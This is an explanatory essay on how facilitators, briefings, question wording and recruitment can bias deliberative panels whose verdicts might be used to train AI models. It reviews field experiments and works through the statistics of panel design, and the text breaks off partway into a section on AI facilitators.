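# Facilitation, briefing and recruitment bias in deliberative panels that set AI training targets

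## What is a deliberative panel, and how can its verdict train a model?

A deliberative minipublic, or panel, is a group of ordinary people who learn about a public question, discuss it and report a judgement. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery, a method called sortition. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) lists several formats, including citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries, consensus conferences and deliberative polls. Some panels have had large effects. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended repealing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters ratified the change in a 2018 referendum. In Oregon, small panels have repeatedly studied ballot initiatives and written statements about them for voters.

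AI developers have begun to consult the public about how their models should behave, and some reformers want them to use full deliberative panels. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal to let minipublics decide how companies may use personal data, cites "alignment assemblies" held with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI as a precedent. But the people who run a panel choose its question, evidence, discussion leaders and recruitment method, and any of these choices may bias the verdict. If a developer then trains a model on that verdict, the bias may affect everyone who uses the model.

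### A panel of 100, from question to report

A developer might commission a panel to consider what its chatbot should do when a user announces a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The developer is then the convener, the body that commissions the panel and sets its question, budget and rules. It could ask "Should the assistant try to talk the user out of it?" or "How should the assistant respond?", but the first wording suggests an answer. The *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making*, published by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), call for a neutral question in plain language and for a team at arm's length from the convener to make the final decisions on process. The OECD wrote these principles for public authorities, but a company asking about its own product has at least as much stake in the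 answer.

Organisers then send invitations. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, describes a two-stage "civic lottery" in which organisers typically post 10,000 to 20,000 letters to a random part of the population, then hold a second draw among those who accept. Suppose 15,000 letters bring 600 acceptances. The second draw selects 100 of the 600, using quotas for age, sex, education and region so that the group roughly matches the census. The quotas don't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as the 600 trusting doctors more than their neighbours do. A vast number of other groups of 100 would also have met the quotas equally well. Mathematically, a sortition algorithm assigns a probability to each acceptable panel and then draws one.

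The members now read a briefing and question witnesses: a pharmacist, a psychiatrist, a patient who gave up a drug against advice, and perhaps a campaigner who thinks software shouldn't second-guess adults. *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Curato, Farrell and colleagues, 2023) defines evidence in this setting as including advocacy and personal testimony as well as expert information. It also reports a recurring worry that sponsors and organisers might use expert evidence to manipulate the outcome. The worry is reasonable, because the organising team chooses the experts and the reading. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, therefore treats the members' right to ask for further information as crucial to public trust.

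The panelists then talk in small groups, for example at ten tables of ten, each with a facilitator. The facilitator is the person, or more recently the program, that runs a group's discussion by keeping time, drawing out quiet members and summing up. *Are they doing what they are supposed to do?* (2013) describes facilitators as guides to the process who are not meant to decide anything but who still have the power to frame the issues.

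Finally, the groups at each table report back, the whole panel drafts its recommendations, and the members vote. A majority is normally enough, and a minority report often accompanies the main one. The OECD's standards give members the final say over the wording and recommend at least four full days of meetings. Suppose 62 members want the assistant to explain the risks once, suggest a call to the prescriber, and then help with whatever the user asked. The other 38 want it to withhold help until the user has spoken to a doctor.

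### Joint recommendations or measured opinions

The imagined panel has just produced shared recommendations, as a citizens' assembly does. Chwalisz stresses that such a process produces one collective view rather than the many individual views that other kinds of public participation yield. In the OECD's collection of 289 cases up to 2020, which Česnulaitytė analyses, the average citizens' assembly had 90 members and met for 18.8 days spread over 47 weeks.

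James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. The average poll in the OECD's collection brought together 226 people for 1.6 days. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. Organisers poll a random sample, send the participants balanced briefing materials, put them in small groups with trained moderators, let them question competing experts, and then ask the original questions again. The verdict is the set of answers to that last, confidential questionnaire, and participants don't have to agree. Opinions can shift substantially. At a 2011 poll on Korean unification, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent.

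According to Stanford's account, such changes represent the conclusions the public would reach with more information and engagement. This assumes that the event contributed only information and engagement, which a before-and-after comparison cannot establish. An account of the method on openDemocracy describes three questionnaires, one at the first interview, one on arrival and one at the end. The difference between the first and third estimates the effect of everything since recruitment, including what people read at home, while the difference between the second and third estimates the effect of the weekend alone. Neither separates what members learned from the influence of a particular moderator or briefing. Without a control group, it is hard even to attribute the changes to the event. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polling events, found that participants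 changed places relative to one another and did not simply shift together. Their tendency to move back towards the average was only modestly stronger than in the control groups, and one of the three events had no control group.

A poll gives a developer a number for every question and shows the disagreement among respondents. An assembly produces written statements, which are closer to rules the developer can use, but they result from drafting and bargaining that a questionnaire avoids.

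### Three routes into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the model behaves. At each step, the training program compares the model's output with what the trainers want and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make that kind of output more likely. The training target is whatever fine-tuning pushes the model towards. A panel's verdict can become part of that target as rankings of answers, written principles, or an amendment to a document that describes intended behaviour.

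Rankings are the most direct. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that OpenAI used for an early assistant:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer.
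3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well.

Forty contractors supplied the human input for this procedure. That was enough for people to prefer the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion, which suggests how much influence a small group can have. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. A panel would replace that group with a different one. Each member might rank four replies to the user with the medicine. One ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, so 100 members who each judge 20 prompts would produce 12,000 comparisons.

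Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this substitution on existing data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used a lottery with quotas matched to the US adult population to draw a panel of 145 from a larger pool of people who had rated chatbot answers, then trained small open models on the panel's choices alone. The training method learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. These models ranked above models trained on the whole pool when judged against 75 principles that a representative American sample had produced in an earlier project. The raters had worked alone, so the result concerns who is on the panel and doesn't show what discussion would add.

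Written principles take a longer path. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the method at Anthropic, and a "constitution" in their sense is a written list of principles used in training. In the original version, the trainers begin with a model that is helpful but has no training against harm, and proceed in two stages:

1. The model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from the list, and rewrites it, often several times over. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the rewritten answers.
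2. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. A model judges which of the two fits a principle better, and its judgements, mixed with human judgements about helpfulness, train a reward model. From there the process runs as it does with human rankings.

The imagined panel's recommendation might become the principle "Choose the response that best explains the risks of stopping a medicine while leaving the decision to the user." In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned statements from the public into principles this way, rewording "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They list the steps that relied on their own judgement, including merging similar statements and deciding how many to keep, a cut-off for which they found no "true" reference point. The imagined panel's principle would not show that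 the vote was 62 to 38, and a model would apply it to a whole dataset of cases that no panel member had seen. However, people can read a principle and argue about it, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts as an advantage over human rankings. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can feasibly summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels.

In the third route, a panel's recommendation goes through a company's own staff. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document on how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a target that the company trains towards and evaluates against. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. A panel's recommendation would be one more proposal, like the survey rankings behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025),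 only some of which led to changes. If the proposal passes, staff write a rule, usually with examples of a good and a bad reply, and later build training data and tests around it. OpenAI gives several reasons why the model may still not follow the rule. Training can lag behind the text or teach something inconsistent with it, no training covers every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. Because staff choose which proposals to adopt and write the rules themselves, they may well filter out a skew in the panel's verdict, but they may equally filter out the verdict itself.

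### When a changed verdict is a distorted one

None of this shows how to recognise a skew, which is harder in a deliberative panel than in an ordinary survey because deliberation is supposed to change minds. Suppose that 45 of the 100 members favoured the explain-then-help answer on the first morning and 62 favoured it at the end. The 17 converts may have learned something about how adults weigh medical risks, or they may have sat with a facilitator who kept returning to personal freedom, and the vote would be the same in either case.

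Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, argues that a change of opinion can never in itself be a criterion of good deliberation, and that a member who learns a lot and keeps the same view may have deliberated well. According to her review, theorists broadly agree that a good change should reflect sound knowledge, or empathy and understanding, or at least the absence of group pressure. She cites a Finnish study in which citizens discussed immigration and their opinions polarised in an anti-immigrant direction. The researchers identified the low number of immigrants in the discussion groups as one important reason. Few people would call that a good cause of opinion change, and finding it required studying the groups.

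Decision theory offers a more usable test. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman discuss the principle of invariance, which requires that different descriptions of the same problem lead to the same preference, and show that people often violate it. The principle can be extended to panels by randomly assigning groups to different facilitators, briefings or wordings of the question. If those differences should not matter, the groups should reach the same verdict, apart from chance. A distortion is then a change in the verdict caused by a feature of the process that should make no difference. Panelists can still change their minds without distortion, provided the direction of the change does not depend on a feature such as who facilitates.

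We can write the share of a group voting for a given answer as Y = *m* + *b* + *e*, where *m* is a level common to all groups, *b* is the effect of the variant the group received, and *e* is chance, including whom the lottery drew and who spoke first. Invariance holds when *b* is the same for every variant. Random assignment lets an organiser test this, because without it the tables with one kind of facilitator might also have held a different kind of person.

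The last two terms behave very differently when an organiser adds groups. Averaging over more panels shrinks *e*. If true support is 62 per cent, simple sampling theory gives the result from one panel of 100 a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and two identical panels will differ by more than 13 points about one time in twenty even if both are run properly. (The real scatter is probably larger, because people who have talked for four days no longer vote independently.) Averaging 25 panels reduces the standard error to about 1 point. Sana and colleagues note that averaging over several independently drawn panels would steady their training signal in the same way. Some organisers already run multiple panels. The OECD's collection includes 57 uses of the German "planning cell" format, with 247 panels in total.

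Adding panels does not shrink bias, the *b* term. If the briefing adds 8 points to one answer and all 25 panels read it, the average settles 8 points too high, and the extra panels only make the wrong figure look more precise. World Wide Views, an international format, brought around 10,000 people together in 76 national panels on climate and energy in 2015, and every panel watched the same videos. If those videos had leaned one way, using 76 panels instead of one would not have reduced the bias, and comparing the panels would not have revealed it, because they had all seen the same material.

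Whether an influence counts as bias or random error can depend on the design. One facilitator's personal enthusiasm biases a panel that he or she runs alone. If forty facilitators with unrelated enthusiasms share the work, most of the effect cancels out, though any habit they all learned in the same training course remains. Recruitment is harder to handle, because everyone available for random assignment has already agreed to take part. Organisers therefore can't learn about the people who ignored the invitation by comparing groups within the panel. They have to vary the invitation itself or compare the panel with outside data.

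Testing a panel for bias does not require a neutral baseline, so a verdict can meaningfully be called distorted even if no undistorted verdict exists. It does look right that no process is neutral, since every briefing leaves something out, every facilitator has a manner and every question has to be worded somehow. But an experiment can estimate the difference in *b* between two briefings without anyone knowing *m*, and without either briefing being neutral. Suppose the convener would have been equally happy to use either briefing, and one produces 62 per cent and the other 48 per cent, a larger gap than chance allows. The choice of briefing then decided the majority, and the convener has learned this without settling which figure is correct.

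The reply has limits. Comparing the variants cannot reveal a slant they all share, so that slant stays in *m*. Somebody also has to judge which differences between variants should not matter. If one briefing mentions that stopping certain drugs abruptly can cause seizures and the other omits it, the panels ought to disagree. Even a change of wording can hint at what the writer thinks is normal or important.

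A failure of invariance also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Many people have no settled view on how far a chatbot should press a stranger about medication, and they may reasonably reach either verdict depending on which consideration they heard first. But the developer still has to train on one of the two verdicts, and it cannot honestly describe that verdict as what an informed public wants.

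## How much do facilitators and small groups change what people conclude?

The invariance test requires groups that differ only in who runs them, and three field experiments come close to this. In two, facilitators who could press a view changed the results considerably. In the third, facilitators were told to keep their opinions to themselves, and the researchers found no sign that participants moved towards those opinions. Small groups also seem to do less damage than critics of deliberation expect, although facilitators may be part of the reason.

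### Facilitators who take a side

In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum on its economic priorities and the oil revenue it hoped for. The forum was open to all citizens, not just a panel selected by lottery, but the organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to 148 groups at 56 sites. Many leaders ran several groups. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) compared the answers that groups gave under different leaders. On many questions, the leader's identity accounted for more than a third of the variation between groups.

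A share of variation, which statisticians call R², is not the same thing as a leader's power to change a result. Humphreys and colleagues connect the two with a simple model of a choice between two options. Left alone, a group would pick option 1 with probability *q*. A share *α* of leaders favour option 1, and a leader who dislikes the group's choice can reverse it with probability *β*. Groups whose leader favours option 1 then pick it with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*β*, groups whose leader opposes it do so with probability *q*(1 − *β*), and the gap between them is exactly *β*. If *p* is the overall share of groups that pick option 1, it follows that

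R² = *α*(1 − *α*)*β*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

R² never exceeds *β*, so it is a lower bound on how often leaders can impose their will. When *q* and *α* are both one half, R² equals *β*². An R² of one third would then mean that leaders reverse about 58 per cent of the results they dislike, or 29 per cent of all results.

The bound holds for the true R², but an estimate from a limited number of meetings tends to be too high. Between thirty and forty leaders ran about four groups each, and averages over so few groups differ by chance. With 35 leaders and 148 groups, chance alone would produce an R² of about 23 per cent. The usual correction would reduce a raw R² of one third to about 13 per cent, and *β* in the example above from 58 to about 36 per cent. Chance is much less likely to explain the whole pattern. After allowing for differences between locations, Humphreys and colleagues could reject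 the hypothesis of no leader effect at the 90 per cent level on nine of twelve questions, when about one rejection would be expected by chance.

How leaders influenced the reported conclusions is less clear. They may have persuaded people, people may have held back views the leader disliked, or the leaders, who also reported their groups' conclusions, may have misreported them. Private surveys of individuals showed no significant average change on any question except the preferred tax rate, which fell from 16 to 11 per cent. That fits silence or misreporting better than mass persuasion, though leaders who persuaded their groups in opposite directions would also leave the average unchanged. Humphreys and colleagues also can't rule out an explanation they find convoluted, that something else about a leader, such as age, might have moved the group and the leader might then have adopted the group's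 view.

An experiment at Yale University removed that last doubt by assigning facilitators the opinions they expressed. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, let the 107 students of a politics course choose their own coursework by binding majority vote. The students didn't know they were in an experiment. In 24 groups of four to six, they filled in a confidential survey, discussed the writing requirement for fifteen minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam. Graduate students moderated, each using a randomly assigned script. Some read neutral statements. Others read three short arguments for one option, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke.

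Most students preferred three short papers to one short and one long paper, and a midterm plus a final exam to a single cumulative final. The votes for these more popular options were as follows.

| Vote | Neutral moderator | Moderator backed the popular option | Moderator backed the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short papers | 83% | 97% | 62.5% |
| Midterm plus final | 93.9% | 100% | 74.1% |

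On the writing requirement, moderators raised support for the popular option by 14 points and for the unpopular one by 20.5. On the exam, they lowered support for the popular option by 19.8 points when they argued against it, but raised it by only 6 when they argued for it, because nearly everyone already supported it. The 14-point shift was limited in the same way, since support could have risen by at most 17 points. Spada and Vreeland therefore put more weight on the cases where the moderator argued for the less popular side. The popular option kept its majority under every script, but a 20-point shift would have reversed the verdict of the imagined panel on prescribed medicines, which split 62 to 38.

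These figures are less precise than they look. The 14-point shift is significant only at the 10 per cent level and disappears once the analysis allows for what students thought beforehand. The 20.5-point shift holds in every specification that Spada and Vreeland tried, but they treated students in the same group as independent observations, even though those students had just argued with one another and listened to the same moderator. If answers within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would grow by about 43 per cent and the 20.5-point shift would narrowly miss significance at the 5 per cent level, though it would still be significant if the correlation were 0.1.

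It is also unclear whether the endorsements or the reasons given for them moved the students, because each script combined the two and Spada and Vreeland did not try to separate their effects. Some of the reasons were good. Moderators who favoured the long paper, for example, reminded students that they could use the short paper as a draft for it, and a student who changed sides on hearing this may have been reasoning well. This is still a problem for an organiser, because a student in the next room, with a different moderator, heard a different reminder.

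Spada and Vreeland may have underestimated how much a facilitator can influence a group. The moderators complained that the script paralysed them, none of them had any power over the students' grades, and the students understood the question well. On the other hand, undergraduates may defer to graduate students more than adults would defer to a hired facilitator. Spada and Vreeland doubt that this happened at Yale but can't rule it out.

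A procedural rule also changed a vote. Groups were randomly assigned to half an hour of either free discussion or discussion in which everyone had to speak once before anyone spoke twice. The rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points in the first vote, regardless of what the moderator said, but had no significant effect in the second. Few people would call an equal-turns rule biased, and a convener choosing between the two formats would probably think only about fairness and time.

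### Facilitators who keep quiet

Tanzania discovered large reserves of natural gas in 2010. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) tested what ordinary citizens would want done with the gas money. The experiment was designed partly to check whether São Tomé's problem would recur. The researchers surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods across the country. A random subset of 702 people watched a half-hour film on the arguments for and against various gas policies. The researchers randomly chose 401 of these people to invite to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Everyone else surveyed served as a comparison. Interviewers phoned everyone again some weeks later and reached 93 per cent.

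People who saw the film but stayed at home scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on a quiz about the gas discovery, but their average policy views stayed within 0.03 standard deviations of the comparison group's on all five topics. Among those invited to Dar es Salaam, support for selling the gas abroad rather than providing cheap energy at home rose by 0.27 standard deviations, and support for handing out the revenue in cash fell by 0.29. Their wish to spend the money soon did not change. Sandefur and colleagues attribute the changes to deliberation itself and not to information. However, the experiment tested the whole event, including two days of questioning national experts, and did not isolate the effect of small-group discussion.

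In Dar es Salaam the participants sat in 25 groups of about fifteen, which the organisers reshuffled halfway through. They told facilitators to encourage people to speak and to express no opinion themselves. Facilitators were matched with groups at random, so Sandefur and colleagues could check whether people whose facilitator favoured, say, cash payments came to favour them more, and found that they did not. The estimated effect was 0.023, on a scale where 1 would mean that a difference in facilitators' views carried over in full to participants, and the upper end of the margin of error was only about 0.07.

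The facilitators also did not seem to bias the discussion or the record of it. Observers took notes on the tone of each group, the facilitators wrote their own summaries, and the researchers compared both with participants' answers. One comparison produced a significant result, but in the unexpected direction, with reports leaning away from the facilitator's own view. The paper's column headings and text are inconsistent about whether the facilitators or the note-takers wrote those reports, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result.

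One co-author, Fishkin, invented the format and holds its trademark, which supports research at his Stanford centre. This is a reason to want replications by others, though the researchers registered their main outcome measures before the event.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. In São Tomé each group gave a collective answer, which its leader helped report. In Tanzania each person answered alone by phone, so a facilitator could not misreport the answers, and participants who kept quiet during the discussion could still answer honestly. Sandefur and colleagues credit this arrangement, along with facilitator training, the balanced briefing and the absence of any demand for consensus.

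Private answers can't be the whole explanation, because the Yale students also voted by secret ballot, and no group had to agree. The Yale moderators stated an opinion, whereas the Tanzanian ones did not. An earlier experiment by Farrar and colleagues, which Spada and Vreeland cite, supports the idea that this difference matters. It compared passive with active moderators, none of whom expressed a view, and found no robust difference in participants' policy opinions. An active facilitator may therefore do little harm as long as nobody can tell what he or she thinks. But the Yale students also voted moments after hearing the last argument, whereas any influence on the Tanzanians had weeks to fade. None of the three experiments varied these features one at a time.

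In São Tomé the researchers looked for any consistent difference between leaders, whatever its cause, while in Tanzania they tested whether people moved towards what the facilitator believed. A facilitator who habitually calls on the most confident speaker first might skew every group they run without having any opinion about gas, and only the São Tomé method would detect it. Sandefur and colleagues could not use that method because each facilitator led only one session on each topic. They could test whether the groups ended up further apart than chance would allow, and found that they did not. This counts against strong facilitator effects of any kind, though with 25 groups it can't exclude moderate ones.

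Which case a developer's panel resembles depends on its format. A deliberative poll with silent facilitators and private questionnaires is like the Tanzanian event. An assembly that drafts joint recommendations is more like São Tomé, because someone at each table has to sum up the group's views.

A facilitator can shape a discussion without holding or revealing any view about the answer. In Magdeburg, Germany, researchers gave three small groups the same briefing and materials and asked each how to make the city centre more attractive to pedestrians. One group of five had no facilitator. A group of seven had a professional facilitator who had them work alone, in pairs and as a whole group, and telephone acquaintances who might see things differently. The third group, also of five, used dynamic facilitation, in which people speak only to the facilitator, one at a time and for as long as they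 like, while she writes their points on flip charts.

The group without a facilitator finished in an hour and three quarters, although it had three hours. One man proposed a procedure, nobody objected aloud, and he took 31 per cent of the talking time. The others made a woman the scribe because, as one of the men put it, women mostly have better handwriting. People in the dynamic group reported the widest differences of perspective, with an average rating of 4.2, compared with 1.8 in the group without a facilitator and 1.3 in the mixed-methods group. The mixed-methods group was the most willing to work with others on the city's future. The distribution of talking time looked similar in all three groups, and the two people who spoke least in each were women.

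The study had seventeen participants and one group per style, so any of these differences could reflect who happened to be in each group. The researchers also didn't test whether the styles led to different recommendations, but the ratings suggest how they could. After the same conversation, people who believe everyone agreed might well draft different rules from people who believe opinions were far apart.

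### What happens inside the group

Even with a perfect facilitator, members influence one another, and critics have long worried that this could shift their views in three ways. Members may converge for the sake of harmony (homogenisation), the group may move further towards the side it already leaned to (polarisation), or it may move towards the views of its men and its richer or better-educated members (domination).

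Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for all three in 21 deliberative polls. Most took place in Britain and the United States, on topics that ranged from crime to electricity supply. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave them 2,601 cases. They placed every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined the drifts as follows:

- Homogenisation is the standard deviation of a group's attitudes before discussion minus the standard deviation afterwards.
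- Polarisation is the change in the group's average, with a plus sign if it moves towards the nearer end of the scale.
- Domination is the change in the group's average, with a plus sign if it moves in the direction of the advantaged members' starting average.

If social pressure drove opinion change, all three numbers should be well above zero, and each drift should occur in far more than half the cases. Groups converged in 59.5 per cent of cases but polarised in only 45.4 per cent. They moved towards the advantaged members in 44.7 to 48.5 per cent, depending on whether advantage was defined by sex, education, income or all three. The average drifts were tiny. Luskin and colleagues give the example of a group of twenty in which one person near each end of the scale moves 0.1 towards the middle and the other eighteen stay put. That would reduce the standard deviation by 0.015, slightly more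 than the average reduction of 0.013 across the real groups.

Luskin and colleagues conclude that the participants mostly weighed the merits. They reason that, outside deliberation, partisan media and like-minded friends push people's opinions towards the extremes, while ignorance and inattention leave them near the middle. Honest deliberation should undo some of each, so opinions should move towards the middle about half the time and towards the extremes the other half.

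The numbers are consistent with that account, but also with others. A slanted briefing that pushed every group in the same direction would look like polarisation in groups that already leaned that way and like moderation in the rest, and the two could largely cancel out. The slight convergence may not come from discussion. *Beyond Polarization*, the analysis of three large online deliberative polls, reports that people in the control groups, who only answered the survey twice, also moved closer together. Fishkin is again a co-author of the study of 21 polls, and all the polls used his format. Pressure to converge is likely to be stronger in an assembly that has to agree on a text.

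Facilitators may also keep groups from polarising. Spada and Vreeland note that groups tend to polarise in laboratory experiments without moderators, but not in deliberative polls, which have them. Many professional moderators have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time, so they may steer groups away from sharp disagreement without meaning to. Strandberg and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2019 and found that a trained facilitator who upheld discussion rules reduced polarisation among like-minded people. Most conveners would welcome that effect, but it still means that facilitation changes the verdict, and facilitators with the same training would change it in the same way.

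The evidence on advantaged speakers is also reassuring, though it has a similar gap. Women often speak less, as they did in Magdeburg, and Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker in which women had markedly less voice unless there were many of them or the group had to decide unanimously. But in the 21 polls, the people who talked most did not, on average, win others over, and Sandefur and colleagues found no significant pull towards the views of men, the better-off or the better-educated in Tanzania.

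The Tanzanian estimates are rough, however. On cash payments, the estimated effect of the whole group's initial opinion was 0.14, with a margin of error from about −0.3 to nearly 0.6. At the upper end, a group that began one point more favourable than another would end more than half a point more favourable because of its membership. The estimates for men and for the better-off are more precise but don't rule out a modest effect. Men and women also responded differently to the same event, with men becoming distinctly more supportive of publishing gas contracts and overseeing the revenue. Women did not follow them, so the men did not dominate, but the average verdict still depends on how many men and women attend.

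Discussion can also reorder participants by how strongly they favour a proposal, and averages and spreads don't show this. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings after discussion are 3, 5, 7 and 9, their order is unchanged. If they end at 5, 3, 7 and 9 instead, the average and spread are the same as in the first outcome, but the first two people have swapped places. *Beyond Polarization* calls this reordering opinion mixing and measures it with Kendall's rank correlation, *τ*, which is the number of pairs of people who keep their order minus the number who reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. In the first outcome, *τ* is 1. In the second, five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so *τ* is 4/6, or 0.67.

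Stanford ran two of the three events as forums with Meta, one in 2022 on harm and governance in virtual worlds and one in 2023 on generative AI. People who deliberated changed places with one another more than the controls did on 97 per cent of the questions in the first forum and 93 per cent in the second. The spread of opinion rose on some questions and fell on others. These results are evidence against the idea that discussion merely moves everyone towards the middle together.

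The reshuffled ranking is weaker evidence that people reasoned their way to new positions, which is the interpretation the paper leans toward. Twenty facilitators who each pulled their own table in a different direction would reshuffle the ranking of the whole sample just as thoroughly. That can't have happened here, because the same automated moderator managed the speaking queue in every room, but a persuasive participant in each room could have had the same effect, as could tired people answering carelessly after several sessions.

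At the third event, in 2021, 617 participants from American colleges discussed political and economic reforms in 116 online groups. A language model coded 6,232 of their statements for which side each took, how well it was justified and whether it contained anything new. The more support a group voiced for a proposal, the more its members later moved towards it, even after allowing for their initial opinions. This link was only slightly weaker for members who had not spoken on the topic, so speakers reporting a change of mind can't fully explain it. The link was stronger in groups that gave better justifications, but new information made no comparable difference.

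Nobody assigned arguments to groups at random, so something else about the groups may explain the pattern. If the pattern is causal, a small group's verdict depends partly on whether it happens to include someone who can argue well for one side. Across many groups, these chance differences should roughly cancel out. The researchers left out questions about identity and demographics, so their data can't show whether people found the same argument more convincing when it came from a man or a graduate.

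### How many independent tables does a panel have?

An organiser can work out in advance how much it helps to share the tables among several facilitators.

Suppose *T* tables discuss a question and *F* facilitators share the work equally, each assigned at random. Call the variance of the tables' results *V*, and let *r* be the share of it that comes from who facilitates. The rest comes from who sits at the table and how the talk happens to go. Averaging over the tables divides that second part by *T*, but it divides the facilitators' part only by *F*, because a facilitator brings the same habits to every table he or she runs. The variance of the panel's average is therefore

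*V* × [*r*/*F* + (1 − *r*)/*T*]

If every table were independent, the variance would be *V* divided by the number of tables, so the panel carries as much information as 1 / [*r*/*F* + (1 − *r*)/*T*] independent tables.

With twelve tables and a facilitator share of one third, which is the São Tomé figure at face value, three facilitators running four tables each make the bracket (1/3)/3 + (2/3)/12 = 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6, so the twelve tables count as six independent ones. If one facilitator runs them all, the bracket is 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18, and they count as about 2.6. The table below adds other arrangements and a facilitator share of 13 per cent, which is what remains if the São Tomé figure needs correcting for chance.

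| Facilitators for 12 tables | Effective tables, facilitator share one third | Effective tables, facilitator share 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Hiring more facilitators can help far more than seating more people. If facilitators account for one third of the variation between tables, a hundred tables run by one facilitator provide less information than three tables run by different facilitators. If facilitators differ as little in their effects as they seem to have in Tanzania, that share is close to zero and the number of facilitators hardly matters, but a convener seldom knows beforehand whether this is the case.

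An organiser who relies on one facilitator will also be unaware of the problem. Suppose support for the explain-then-help answer varies between tables with a standard deviation of 18 points when each table has a different facilitator. If one person facilitates every table, the tables all share that person's influence, and the standard deviation falls to about 14.7 points. With twelve tables, the organiser would divide this by the square root of twelve and report a standard error of 4.2 points. The true standard error is 11.2 points, because another facilitator might have produced a different result.

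Giving every table its own facilitator keeps that error as small as possible, but makes it impossible to separate the facilitators' influence from chance differences between tables. Humphreys and colleagues could estimate leaders' influence in São Tomé because many leaders ran several groups. If six facilitators each ran two of twelve tables, and facilitators accounted for a third of the variation between tables, the effective number of tables would fall by a quarter, but organizers could roughly estimate how much the facilitators mattered.

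## Does an AI facilitator or summariser remove that influence?

An organiser worried that facilitators will influence their tables in different ways could replace them all with one program. Some programs only manage the order of speakers, while others talk to the group or write up its views. Experiments suggest that groups reach much the same average verdict with a program that only manages turns as with human moderators. However, a chatbot that restates people's proposals may shift a decision, and AI summaries reflect unusual views less well than common ones.

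### Programs that only manage turns

In November 2023, researchers in Finland held a deliberative poll, the Citizens' Parliament, on four citizens' initiatives about drug policy and fuel taxes. They randomly divided the 671 participants between three settings (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*). In a Helsinki hotel, 200 people met face to face with human moderators, while 234 met by video with human moderators and 237 met by video with an automated one. Everyone met in groups of about ten, received the same briefing and could question experts.

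The automated moderator was an algorithm developed at Stanford University. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford platform that runs without a human moderator, managing the speaking queue and agenda and nudging participants. The human moderators in Finland had a similarly narrow job and could step in only if the conversation stalled or if someone dominated it, said nothing or was disrespectful. The same people moderated online and in the hotel.

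In all three settings, opinion moved towards a more liberal drug policy and away from cheaper fuel. Across all participants, average support for a trial of supervised drug-use rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Grönlund and Herne, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, report slight differences in how far opinions moved, but conclude that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall. Herne, quoted in Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, also says the automated version was considerably cheaper.

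This is good evidence that a simple program can replace trained, neutral moderators without changing the direction of the verdict, but weaker evidence that the size of the change stays the same. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a correlation of 0.05 within groups, the margin of error for a difference between the two online settings would be about half a point either way, which is large compared with the average change of 0.7. The experiment also can't show how the program compares with facilitators who press a view, because the Finnish moderators were instructed not to. Two of the Stanford researchers who took part, Fishkin and Siu, also co-wrote the chapter on the platform.

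### Chatbots that join the conversation

A language model can join the discussion as well as manage the queue. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the effect of this in two experiments with 879 participants (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*). Groups of three held three five-minute text chats, each about how to divide money between a different set of three charities. Each participant privately proposed a split before and after each chat. Their choices determined how the researchers gave away $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the result.

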